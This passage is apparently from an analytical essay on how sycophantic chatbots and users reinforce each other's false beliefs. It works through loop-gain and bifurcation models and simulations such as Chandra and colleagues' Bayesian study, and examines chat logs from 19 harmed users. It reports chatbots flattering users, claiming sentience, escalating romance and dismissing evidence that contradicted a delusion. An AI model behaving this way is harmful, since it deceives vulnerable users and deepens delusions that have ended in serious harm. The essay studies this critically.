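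A loop with G below 1 can still greatly amplify an outside influence on the user's belief. If the user's equation includes a constant outside push u, such as continuing lack of sleep, the belief would settle at u/(1−r) without the chatbot. With the chatbot, each pass around the loop adds G times the previous contribution, so the belief settles at 1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1−G) times that level. The loop doubles the effect of the push at G = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at G = 0.9.

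The same formula appears in research on writing style. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), people adopt some of a model's style while a personalized model adapts to each of them. Personalization increases the differences between authors by a factor of 1/(1−ρλ), where ρ is the degree of personalization and λ (not the growth factor above) is the author's tendency to adopt the model's style. The system converges, so personalization exaggerates people's differences but doesn't make them grow without limit.

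### One chatbot with two users

If r = 0.8 and s = 0.7, then (1−r)(1−s) = 0.06. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a chatbot with b = 0.4 talks to one user with a = 0.2 and another with a = 0.1. For the first user, G is 0.08/0.06, or about 1.33, and the belief escalates. For the second, G is about 0.67, and the belief settles at three times the level that the outside push alone would produce. The table adds a less responsive chatbot.

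| | User with a = 0.1 | User with a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with b = 0.2 | G = 0.33, settles at 1.5 times | G = 0.67, settles at 3 times |
| Chatbot with b = 0.4 | G = 0.67, settles at 3 times | G = 1.33, escalates |

Only one of the four pairs escalates. Swapping in either the other user or the other chatbot prevents the escalation, so the outcome depends on the combination of user and chatbot. This is a numerical example of the weak claim, since someone who knew b and s exactly would still need a and r to predict the outcome.

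The table does not support the strong claim. Any chatbot with b below 0.3 would be stable with both users. The original chatbot would also be stable with both if s fell from 0.7 to 0.5, because G for the more responsive user would then be 0.8. If everyone used the same chatbot, all the differences in outcome would come from the users, but changing the chatbot could still prevent every escalation.

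The example also shows why short tests can mislead. Each user starts at h = 1 with a neutral chatbot (c = 0) and no outside push. After five turns with the b = 0.4 chatbot, the user who will escalate is at 0.71 and the one who will settle is at 0.51, both below their starting point. The escalating belief then grows by only about 3.7% per turn, so it takes 19 turns to double. Growth this slow would be hard to spot in a test of 20 or 25 turns, but its effect would be overwhelming in a conversation as long as Brooks's.

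The settling pair (G = 0.67) is also slow. Without a chatbot, a passing shift in the user's belief would fade by half in about three turns. In this pair, the shift eventually fades so slowly that each halving takes more than 15 turns. A loop can therefore prolong a false belief without making it escalate.

A user's vulnerability depends both on how strongly they respond to replies (a) and on how much of their earlier belief they keep (r). Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis often form overconfident beliefs on minimal evidence, possibly because they give new information too much weight relative to what they already believe. Suppose a user averages the two, with weight k on the reply and 1−k on their earlier belief. Then a and 1−r both equal k, so the gain, a/(1−r), is 1 for any k. Giving new information more weight would make this user's beliefs change faster without changing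 the gain. The gain rises only if the user gives replies more weight without giving earlier beliefs correspondingly less.

### Saturation and the Echo Trap

When G is above 1, the two equations predict endless growth, which is impossible for a person's confidence. A realistic model needs saturation, the flattening of a response as it nears its limit. Saturation creates new fixed points, which are states the loop stays in once it reaches them. A fixed point is stable if the person and chatbot return to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

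Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build such a model with a single variable. They measure belief in log-odds, H = ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the user's probability for the delusional view. H is zero when p is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. The echo gain is how strongly the chatbot's replies mirror the user's current belief, and the flattery gain is how much this mirroring moves the user. Their product, K, is the strength of the feedback. A user unmoved by flattery has a flattery gain near zero, so K is also near zero, however sycophantic the chatbot is.

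Something has to pull the user back. Ghosh and colleagues assume that, without a chatbot, the user drifts towards the delusional view at rate q₁ and towards the objective view at rate q₂, which gives dp/dt = q₁(1−p) − q₂p. Rewriting this in log-odds and adding the feedback gives

dH/dt = K H + q₁(1+e^−H) − q₂(1+e^H)

If both rates equal q, the right-hand side becomes K H − 2q sinh H, where sinh H is (e^H − e^−H)/2. For small H, sinh H is almost equal to H, so the belief changes at a rate of about (K − 2q)H. It therefore grows when K > 2q, which confirms their threshold, and the ratio K/2q plays the same role as G. Far from zero, sinh H grows roughly exponentially while the feedback grows only in proportion to H, so the pull back toward zero eventually cancels the feedback and the belief stops rising.

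Below the threshold value of K, the only fixed point is indifference (p = 50%), and it is stable. Above the threshold, indifference becomes unstable and a stable fixed point appears on each side, one delusional and one objective. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, named after the shape of the graph of fixed points against K. A perfectly balanced user could end up at either stable point, and a slight initial leaning determines which.

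The two new states are mild close to the threshold, although Ghosh and colleagues describe them as extreme. With q = 0.5, the threshold is K = 1. Solving the equation gives a delusional fixed point of 68% when K is 1.1 and 90% when K is 2. K would have to be about 10.8 to hold a user at 99%. Crossing the threshold alone would therefore leave a user far less certain than Brooks was.

The decay term is also questionable as psychology. Ghosh and colleagues say that below the threshold the user acts as a rational Bayesian integrator. But a Bayesian who receives no new evidence keeps their current belief, while this user drifts back towards a baseline. If the user never forgets (q = 0 here, or r = 1 in the two-variable model), any positive feedback leads to escalation. The perfectly rational user whom Batista and Griffiths describe never forgets, so steady confirmation is enough to make that user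 certain. How quickly real people drift back after a chat ends is therefore one of the most important unknowns.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

Most people don't start out perfectly balanced. If q₁ = 0.4 and q₂ = 0.6, a user without a chatbot would settle at 40%, leaning slightly towards the truth. As K increases from zero, the user becomes more certain of the truth, because the chatbot echoes that leaning as readily as it would echo a delusion. The delusional state appears only at K ≈ 1.68, already at a probability of 72%, together with an unstable fixed point that separates it from the objective state. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable state appear together, or meet and vanish. Ghosh and colleagues give K² > 4q₁q₂ as a necessary condition for two stable states. In this example the condition is K > 0.98, so values of K between 0.98 and about 1.68 meet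 it without creating a delusional state.

At K = 2, the stable states are at 7% and 84%, and the dividing line is at 61%. A user who starts at 40% ends up at 7%. If a bad week or a persuasive friend raises that user above 61%, they end up at 84% with the same chatbot. Two people with the same a, r and chatbot can therefore reach different stable states because of something that happened before or outside the conversation.

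The user's path out of the delusional state differs from the path in, a property called hysteresis. Reducing K from 2 to 1.8 would not free a user who is already in that state, because it persists until K falls below about 1.68. Contrary evidence, modelled as a constant push towards the truth, can also end the delusional state. As the push grows, the user's belief falls gradually from 84% to about 76%. Once the push exceeds 0.33, the state vanishes and the belief drops to about 6%. When the push stops, the belief stays near 7%. Bringing the delusion back would take a push of more than 1.5 in the other direction.

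Brooks's sudden loss of belief after Gemini's answer looks rather like this collapse. However, a single reply is a brief shock, not a constant push, and good new evidence might have changed his mind just as abruptly without any tipping point. We can't tell from his case which of these happened.

Ghosh and colleagues represent belief as a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys. Their published formula for the landscape omits a term, (q₂−q₁)H, that follows from their own equation. The error makes no difference when the two rates are equal, but it distorts the valleys when the user has a leaning. The term does appear in their later formula for the distribution of beliefs.

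The simulations also include random variation in the information the chatbot retrieves from the internet. In one set of 50 runs, every simulated user began almost exactly at indifference, but some ended in the delusional state and others in the objective one. Near the dividing line, then, the outcome would depend partly on chance, and even complete knowledge of the person and the chatbot would not be enough to predict it.

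Retrieved information can also strengthen the loop. Honest sources push H towards the truth by an amount that depends on the weight w the user gives to citations. But a chatbot that selects true information to suit the user supplies evidence in proportion to H, so the total feedback becomes K + wz, where z is the strength of the selection. A user who is immune to flattery has K near zero but can still be trapped if wz is larger than 2q. Batista and Griffiths identified this danger of accurate but selected examples, and the model here adds a threshold for it.

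### Friends, teachers and strangers

A model of one user and one chatbot leaves out everyone else the user talks to. In the two-variable model, a friend who doesn't share the belief adds a pull of strength w towards zero, which changes 1−r to 1−r+w. For the pair that escalates at G = 1.33, a pull of 0.1 lowers G to 0.89. Losing such a friend would raise G, which makes the idea that isolation matters somewhat more precise. A friend who has adopted the belief, as Brooks's friend Louis did, provides no such pull.

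In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti place many copies of their user in a social network. Each copy has its own sycophantic chatbot, random noise and a tendency J to conform to its neighbours. Physicists call equations of this kind, which combine a steady drift with random kicks, Langevin equations. A small number of well-connected "teachers" ignore everyone else and move towards the truth at a constant speed v. The model reduces to the average belief of the ordinary members, and a two-state trap can exist only if

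C = (K − J⟨k⟩ω) / (2√(q₁q₂)) ≥ 1

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of connections per person and ω is the share of connections that lead to teachers. Contact with informed people thus subtracts directly from the chatbot's feedback. Ghosh and colleagues also derive the time at which the average belief tips out of the delusional state. Their formula matches simulations on several kinds of large network, but not on networks where people's friends tend to know each other, as they do in most real communities.

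The assumptions guarantee the rescue, so it is less impressive than it looks. The teachers' log-odds move towards the truth without limit, so their pull also grows without limit, and any number of teachers will eventually overcome any chatbot. The default settings for the first set of simulations (K = 1, q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.4) also give C ≈ 0.88 before any teachers are added, which means there is no trap by the paper's own condition. The population leans towards the delusion until the teachers pull it away.

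Their advice on interventions depends on a similar detail. For a fixed budget, defined as ω times v, they find that a few fast-learning teachers beat many slow ones. This holds only when the teachers start out more deluded than the average belief at the tipping point. When the teachers start closer to the truth, having more of them works better under the same formula.

*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) uses Bayesian reasoning rather than physics and extends an existing simulation of a user and a sycophantic chatbot. After the chat, the user talks to a second person, who treats the user's statements as honest evidence. Ten rounds with someone who had used a fully sycophantic chatbot changed a naive listener's belief by about 10%. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic almost never became deluded themselves, but they passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as users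 who did not know. Konigsberg attributes this to listeners finding nothing obvious to object to when the bias is moderate.

These figures measure the absolute difference between the listener's belief and what it would have been if the user's chatbot had been impartial, so movement towards the truth also counts as contagion. The user passes on to the listener beliefs formed in the loop with the chatbot, but nothing the listener says returns to the chatbot, so the three do not form a larger loop.

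### A chatbot whose sycophancy adapts

All of these models keep the chatbot's responsiveness constant, but Paul Gallacher's 2026 preprint *When Sycophancy Becomes Endogenous* lets it change. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the chatbot's sycophancy in this model changes in response to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up delusional spirals and can produce sycophancy that nobody built in at the start.

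The two-variable model shows how this could happen. Suppose a user with a = 0.2 talks to a chatbot with b = 0.2. G is then 0.67, so the pair is stable. If approving messages gradually raise b, the pair becomes unstable once b passes 0.3, even though the user has not changed. Someone who measured b only on the first day would wrongly predict that the belief would settle.

Satisfaction could raise b through the slow loop of training or the fast loop of context and stored memory. There is little evidence of a general drift through training. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how much chatbots flattered and agreed with people across 30 decision tasks. The chatbots were sycophantic on average, but neither rating showed a substantial upward trend over time. But an average over many users would miss a chatbot that had adapted to one person. Tang and colleagues' long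 conversations don't show whether satisfaction raises b either, because their simulated user kept arguing and never expressed satisfaction.

### Measuring the gain

The two-variable model has four free parameters, so it can fit almost any transcript. One can choose a G above 1 to fit a belief that escalated, or below 1 to fit one that settled. The model becomes testable only when someone measures the parameters separately and uses them to predict what a person and chatbot will do.

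Ghosh and colleagues fitted none of their parameters to data, and they assumed a linear chatbot to keep the mathematics manageable. Mehta and colleagues estimated a strength and a decay rate for each of the four pathways from real chats, but the chats came from 19 people who had come to harm, and the estimates relied on labels on messages rather than measures of belief. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied 266 ordinary users, who either read fixed statements or debated a controversial topic with a standard or personalized language model. Personalization amplified the effects on both the person and the model. This suggests that a and b can both vary with the product's design, but neither can be worked out from the total movement in a debate.

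A person and a chatbot can influence each other without their beliefs escalating. In the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, each one's paranoia drove the other's. This shows that a and b were both above zero for that model. Paranoia would escalate rather than level off only if ab were larger than (1−r)(1−s), which is a much stronger requirement.

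Researchers could measure each number with fairly simple experiments. To find b, they would send a chatbot messages that differ only in how confident the user sounds and score the support in the replies. To find a, they would show people replies that vary randomly in support and record the change in their confidence. They would estimate the persistence r by tracking that confidence after the replies stop, and s by tracking the chatbot's replies after the user turns neutral. The experiments could use harmless false beliefs, such as the one about traffic lights.

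The measurements would have to be precise. In the example with b = 0.4, an estimate of a = 0.13 ± 0.03 puts G anywhere from 0.67 to 1.07. The experiment couldn't show whether the pair would settle at three times the original push or escalate.

### Beliefs that do not fit on one line

Like the rational analysis by Batista and Griffiths, the loop models cannot represent how Brooks's first idea grew into grander ones, because h and H each measure the strength of a single belief.

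*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), which is about recommendation systems and not chatbots, gives each user opinions on several topics, lets the topics influence one another, and ties each opinion to an inner belief that acts as an anchor. Links between topics can change whether the system is stable. Suppose a user holds two beliefs, each with a loop gain of 0.67, so that either would settle on its own. If the chatbot also treats each belief as support for the other, with a cross gain of 0.4, the two rise together with a gain of 1.07, and testing one belief at a time would not reveal the problem.

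In that model, users' opinions converge when their inner beliefs stay constant and the recommender doesn't intervene. The Echo Trap similarly keeps its anchors, q₁ and q₂, fixed. A person's baseline probably doesn't stay constant through 300 hours of conversation, and if it moves with the chat, the pull back towards it is weaker than in these models.

### What would count against the models

In the loop models' escalating example, the reply settles at about 1.2 times the strength of the message, and from then on both grow at the same rate. So if a user's confidence kept climbing long after the support in the replies had levelled off, the loop could not be driving the increase.

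If the feedback loop has tipping points, and many similar people talk to the same highly responsive chatbot, their final beliefs should gather in two clusters with few people in between. A single broad spread would count against two stable states, but would be compatible with amplification at a loop gain below 1. A more direct test would be to make the chatbot less responsive halfway through a conversation. If there is hysteresis, some people who have already adopted the false belief should keep it, even though they would never have adopted it if the chatbot had been less responsive from the start. If they all returned to the beliefs of people who had used the less responsive chatbot throughout, there would be no hysteresis, and making the chatbot less responsive would be enough to undo the change.

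## Simulations that cut the feedback link

In a simulation, researchers can cut the link from the user's messages to the chatbot's replies and leave everything else unchanged. If fewer simulated users then become deluded, the link accounts for the difference. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using a user who updates by Bayes' rule. This user, like the one in Batista and Griffiths's analysis, mistakes selected evidence for a fair sample. The researchers followed each conversation for 100 rounds and counted how many users became almost certain of something false.

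### One round of the model

The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In the simulated world vaccines are safe, so the false view is that they are dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, sampled from their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of such rounds and says the opposite in the other 30%.
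2. The bot privately draws two data points, which Chandra and colleagues compare to the day's headlines. Each headline supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one headline. With probability π (here a measure of sycophancy, not the circle constant), it makes whichever claim most raises the user's confidence in the opinion they just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it is impartial, picking one of the two headlines at random and reporting it truthfully.
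4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is always impartial.

Suppose the user is worried about the flu shot, and there are two headlines, one about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and one about a child who had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial reply reports either one. A sycophantic reply reports the allergic reaction, or falsely claims that the study did find a link. The bot would support the opposite opinion just as readily if the user expressed it in the next round, and it has no goal of convincing anyone that vaccines are dangerous.

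Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99% confidence in the false view at any point. As a rough guide to π in real chatbots, they cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70%.

### A run with constant flattery

At π = 1, every reply confirms the opinion the user has just voiced. The user believes that a headline supporting the false view is 3/5 likely if that view is right and 2/5 likely if it is wrong. Each supporting headline multiplies the odds on the false view by 1.5, and each opposing one divides them by 1.5. Passing the threshold takes a lead of 12 supporting headlines, which gives odds of about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, while a lead of 11 gives about 86 to 1, or 98.9%.

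If the user first voices the opinion that vaccines are dangerous and the bot confirms it, the user's belief in it rises to 60%. In the next round, there is a 60% chance that the user repeats the opinion and moves to 69%, and a 40% chance that they voice the opposite one and return to 50%. Once the user has voiced the first opinion four more times than the opposite one, belief stands at 84% and the user voices the opposite opinion only about one time in six, so the lead tends to grow.

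Chandra and colleagues report that half of all users end up deluded at π = 1, and they explain that the first opinion a user expresses determines which side that user ends on. This explanation is too strong, since only about 74% of users end on the side of their first opinion, according to a short calculation that is not in the paper.

Let w(n) be the chance that a user with a lead of n never falls back to 50%. The lead grows by one with probability 1.5ⁿ/(1+1.5ⁿ) and otherwise shrinks by one. It follows that

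w(n+1) − w(n) = (w(n) − w(n−1)) / 1.5ⁿ

Since w(0) is zero, the successive increases in w are w(1) multiplied by 1, 0.667, 0.296, 0.088, 0.017 and so on. They must add up to 1, because a user with a very large lead practically never falls back. The multipliers sum to 2.07, so w(1) is 1/2.07, or about 48%. The other 52% return to 50%, and from there either side is equally likely, so half of them (26% of all users) still end up on the side where they began, which brings the total to 74%.

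### Invented claims that ignore the user

A bot that always flatters in this model also always disregards the truth, so the 50% figure alone can't show that the feedback matters. Chandra and colleagues therefore added a second bot that cuts the feedback loop. With probability π it makes up a headline at random, regardless of what the user said, and otherwise it is impartial. This bot also deluded some users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every π above zero.

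The settings are simple enough to calculate the size of the difference. At π = 1, the random bot moves the user's lead up or down by one each round with equal probability. For every sequence of rounds that reaches a lead of 12 and then ends below it, a mirror-image sequence ends above it. The chance of reaching 12 within 100 rounds is therefore the chance of finishing at 12 or more (13.6%) plus the chance of finishing above 12 (9.7%), or about 23%.

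The table gives the same kind of calculation for other values of π, based on the paper's settings rather than its charts.

| π | Sycophantic bot (closed loop) | Random bot (open loop) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% |

The feedback makes the largest relative difference when some of the replies are impartial. Random inventions cancel out over time, so the impartial replies move the user towards the truth, but a sycophant's inventions mostly support whichever view the user already favours, so their effect accumulates.

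The feedback also changes how fast users become certain and whether they stay certain. At π = 1, a user of the sycophantic bot takes about 17 rounds on average to reach 99% confidence in either view, compared with 144 for a user of the random bot. Some of the random bot's users later lose their certainty. While 23% of them reach 99% confidence in the false view, only 14% are still there after 100 rounds. The paper's measure doesn't capture this because it counts every user who reaches that level even once. In conversations of more than about 320 rounds, the random bot would score worse than the sycophantic one on this measure, because a random walk with even odds eventually reaches any level.

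With the sycophantic bot, a user whose confidence in the false view is p moves further towards it with probability πp + 0.4(1−π). This probability exceeds one half once p is above a tipping point of 0.4 + 0.1/π, which is 60% confidence at π = 0.5 and 90% at π = 0.2. Below π = 1/6 there is no tipping point, and even a user who has passed 99% confidence tends to drift back to the truth. A π of just 0.1 significantly raises the rate of spirals, as Chandra and colleagues emphasize, but those spirals would reverse if the conversation continued.

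The results also depend heavily on the user starting at 50% confidence. Chandra and colleagues note that a user who leans towards the truth at the start is deluded less often, with the same pattern across conditions. With constant flattery, a user who starts at 31% confidence in the false view ends up deluded about 10% of the time, and one who starts at 16% only about 0.5% of the time, because the bot mostly echoes their disbelief. The model therefore better explains how someone settles an open question wrongly than how they come to believe something they first thought absurd.

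Under the model's assumptions, identical users talking to identical bots at π = 1 split evenly between truth and delusion, so complete knowledge of the bot could not predict what a given user will believe. This supports the weak claim about where the explanation lies. But π is a property of the chatbot, and lowering it from 1 to 0 in the model reduces the rate of delusion from 50% to under 1%, which is the opposite of what the strong claim predicts.

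### Two remedies and their combination

One possible remedy is to stop the bot from inventing anything. Chandra and colleagues modelled this with a factual sycophant, which can report only true headlines but still picks the one that best supports the user. It represents a chatbot that looks up and cites sources but whose training still rewards user approval. The rate of spirals fell overall, but it still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

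Selection works because the bot has two headlines to choose from. Each supports the truth 60% of the time, so both do 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and at least one supports the false view the other 64%. A user who voices the false view therefore gets true but one-sided support for it in 64% of sycophantic replies, compared with 40% of impartial ones. At π = 1, this deludes about 15% of users within 100 rounds, a figure calculated the same way as those in the table.

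Chandra and colleagues used two headlines for convenience. This probably makes the remedy look better than it is, because most subjects that people discuss with chatbots offer far more than two true facts. With ten headlines to choose from, the factual bot would have at least one that supports the false view 99.4% of the time, so it could support that view almost as often as a bot that makes things up.

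The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows exactly how a bot chooses a sycophantic reply but not π, how often it gives one. The user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and, after each reply, updates their beliefs about both π and vaccines. If the bot keeps agreeing with whatever the user says, the user infers a high π and gives its replies less weight.

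The warning greatly reduces delusion. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports that the vertical axis stops at 0.015 for informed users but runs to 0.6 for naive users, so the delusion rate for warned users is never more than about 1.5%. That rate is still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declines from 0.6 upwards because a bot that flatters most of the time is easy to detect. The warned user's belief then stays close to 50%, so they avoid the delusion but are no wiser about vaccines.

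From π = 0.8 upward, the random bot no longer deludes significantly fewer informed users than the sycophant does. Informed users can recognize the sycophant because its replies track their opinions. The random bot's inventions lack that pattern, and at high π there is little true information left to compare them with.

With both remedies together, the rate rises with π and is significantly above baseline from π = 0.2. Surprisingly, the factual bot deludes informed users more often than bots that invent claims do. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting facts leaves weaker statistical evidence of sycophancy. The simulation's settings support this. A sycophant that invents claims agrees with the user every time, while a factual one agrees with a false opinion 64% of the time and a true one 84%. An honest bot would agree 40% and 60% of the time, and a user needs many rounds to distinguish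 it from the factual sycophant.

Some real users who notice flattery react differently from the informed user. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people became more sceptical and others accepted the flattery or liked it. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Chandra and colleagues also mention Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Torres and Allan Brooks both suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. The informed user has no wish for the theory to be true, so the model probably overestimates what a warning can achieve.

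### Is a user who misjudges the bot still ideal?

The paper's title has encouraged a stronger reading than the results support. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the simulated users as "the most epistemically rigorous type", but this doesn't fit the naive user, who produced the high rates. This user applies Bayes' rule correctly but assigns zero probability to the bot being sycophantic, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. An impartial bot would have a less than 1 in 27,000 chance of agreeing with twenty opinions in a row. After such a run, a sensible person would begin to suspect that the bot was not impartial, but the naive user becomes more certain of their belief about vaccines.

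The paper does not discuss a limit on how often a user with a correct picture of the bot can be misled. To move this user from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of a falsehood, the replies must be at least 99 times as likely if the falsehood were true as they are in reality. By the laws of probability, evidence this misleading turns up in at most one conversation in 99. The limit applies to the naive user when π is 0, because their assumption about the bot is then correct, and the 0.7% in the table is within it. For the informed user, the limit applies to the average across all values of π, so their rate can exceed 1% at some values only if it is lower at others. This is consistent with the rise and fall that Chandra and colleagues found.

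The informed user is thus the better test of whether ideal reasoning is enough, and it nearly is. Chandra and colleagues compare the remaining vulnerability to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy. They acknowledge that the remedies can leave only small increases over the baseline, but argue that small increases still matter among a billion users. They are right, but a rate from a model with a 50% starting belief and 100 rounds on one question can't be multiplied by the number of real users.

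The high rates result mostly from the naive user's mistaken assumption about the bot. Many people may make a similar assumption, since Dohnány and colleagues report that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. The rates are stronger evidence of the danger of not knowing how a chatbot picks its replies than of the limits of reason.

Real people might be more or less robust than the naive user, depending on how much weight they give to what a chatbot tells them. A stubborn person who lets each reply multiply the odds by only 1.1 needs 49 net confirmations, and so at least 49 rounds, to reach 99%, while the naive Bayesian takes about 17 rounds on average with constant flattery. Someone who ignores chatbots altogether is safer still. Chandra and colleagues also call their ideal users a theoretical upper bound on how robust people can be, and The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots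 can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* concludes that real people should be expected to do worse, but this doesn't follow for the naive user.

Later papers have mostly built on the result. Ghosh and colleagues credit Chandra and colleagues with the first formal framework. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage emotional attachment over many turns. To argue for studying how such behaviour compounds, it cites the finding that neither remedy is sufficient. Neither paper mentions how low the rates are for informed users.

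*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* acknowledges grounds to worry about sycophantic AI as a scalable source of confirmation tailored to each person, but says its own evidence "should assuage such worries". That evidence concerns decision tasks rather than hundred-round conversations, so the two results don't directly conflict. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that accounts based on sycophancy focus too much on particular beliefs. Chandra and colleagues concede part of this, since their model omits symptoms such as withdrawing from friends and spending excessive time with the chatbot.

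### Two copies of GPT-4o-mini

The user and bot in these simulations exchange only opinions and headlines. In the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini played both roles, which makes the conversations more lifelike but the causes harder to isolate. Every conversation began with a user whose coworkers had not invited them to lunch and who wondered whether this was deliberate. The researchers ran each pairing of a user with a chatbot persona ten times.

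Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Dohnány and colleagues then tested whether each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, controlling for the pairing, the position in the conversation and the speaker's own earlier paranoia. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot (both p < 0.001). A chatbot reply rated one point more paranoid than expected was thus followed by a user message rated about 0.37 points more paranoid.

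The product of the two coefficients is about 0.17, so the loop gain would exceed 1 only if each side also carried over roughly 60% of its own paranoia from one message to the next, assuming both carried over the same share.

Dohnány and colleagues say that simulated users can reveal little about how people think, and that the results are about GPT-4o-mini's tendency to adapt in potentially unhelpful ways. That tendency is partly built into the simulation, because the personas imitated behaviour that might develop over long use. The simulation therefore doesn't show how a chatbot would reach such a state, or that it can. The same model wrote both sides of the conversations and graded them, so a quirk in how it expresses or recognizes paranoia could affect all three roles. The 2025 study used a small model from 2024, and its coefficients can't be carried over to current chatbots.

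The simulation also has no equivalent of the random bot. Two speakers can grow more paranoid together because they influence each other or because both follow the same story to its expected end. Controlling for position in the conversation removes only the part of that drift that all conversations share. The missing comparison would be easy to run because both speakers are programs. The simulated user could receive chatbot replies recorded in a different conversation with the same persona, so that the replies were just as paranoid on average but did not depend on what this user had said. If the user's paranoia rose just as much, the feedback would have added nothing to the increase.

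## What the chat logs of deluded users show

Nobody can ethically run that comparison on people in the middle of a spiral, but many of them still have their transcripts. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gathered the logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Mehta and colleagues, an overlapping team, then fitted a statistical model of mutual influence to 390,447 messages from these people. Their estimates are the closest anyone has come to measuring the feedback loop in real spirals.

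### Who donated the logs

Many of the 19 came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have been through such an episode, and Allan Brooks helped the researchers find participants. Others had already appeared in news stories. The group's founder told Futurism that people had submitted 350 cases, so the 19 are a small share even of those who have come forward.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, slightly more than Mehta and colleagues used. One participant supplied 31% of the messages and the three most active supplied 57%, while five people supplied one conversation each. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the files identify the chatbot, 81% of the messages are from chats with GPT-4o and about 12% are from chats with GPT-5. The results therefore mostly describe GPT-4o, an unusually sycophantic model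 that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

The exported files also hide one way users can steer a chatbot. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another version of a reply. Moore and colleagues had to keep one branch and drop the others. If a user kept regenerating a sceptical reply until a more enthusiastic one appeared, the logs would show only the enthusiastic reply.

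### What the chats contained

In nine of the 19 logs, the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of faster-than-light travel. The chatbot's sentience was a major theme in nine logs. Six logs included rituals, four included beliefs about having supernatural powers, and three included a feeling of being watched. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

The case summaries show influence in both directions between user and chatbot. One participant came to believe they could see into the future, starting from the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, and decided to notify space agencies. Another cited articles and acquaintances' opinions as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced them that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. A third spent a long time writing a screenplay,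 became attached to one of its characters, and had the chatbot play that character. This user had asked for fiction, but developed romantic feelings after the chatbot produced love letters.

Moore and colleagues defined 28 behaviours and had a language model check every message for each one. They classed 15.5% of user messages as delusional thinking, meaning that the user appears to sincerely affirm something impossible or extremely implausible. The chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of its messages, and more than 70% of its messages contained some form of sycophancy.

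Just over 45% of all messages showed behaviours from a group that includes endorsing a delusion, but also mystical themes and treating the chatbot as a person. Futurism overstates this finding when it reports that nearly half of all messages contained delusional ideas contrary to shared reality.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Moore and colleagues think such messages may have kept people talking. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to become romantic, and the logs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

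Two of the researchers confirmed by hand that participants also expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases.

### How far to trust the labels

Moore and colleagues tested the labelling program on 20 messages for each behaviour, ten that it had flagged and ten chosen at random. It agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. The program missed only 8 of the 191 messages in which the raters saw the behaviour, but it wrongly flagged 116 messages in which they did not.

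This matters most for the sycophancy figures. The program flagged 37.5% of chatbot messages as attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas. In the test, the raters agreed with only 4 of its 13 such flags, and they often disagreed with one another too. The true rate is probably well below 37.5%, and the 70% figure for sycophancy in general is likely too high as well.

The labels for delusion endorsement, which the influence model depends on, were better. The raters confirmed 9 of 12 flagged chatbot messages and 8 of 12 flagged user messages. Overall accuracy was 75% for chatbot messages and 70% for user messages, but with only 20 messages of each kind, these percentages could easily be off by 20 points.

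Random labelling errors would obscure the connection between one message and the next, making the measured influence too weak. Labelling errors could also make it too strong, because the labelling program's input included the three previous messages along with the one it was labelling. If a delusional message made the program more likely to label the following one as delusional, the labels would show an influence that was not in the conversation. Mehta and colleagues' model assumes every label is correct, so it can't account for either kind of error.

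### A model with four fading influences

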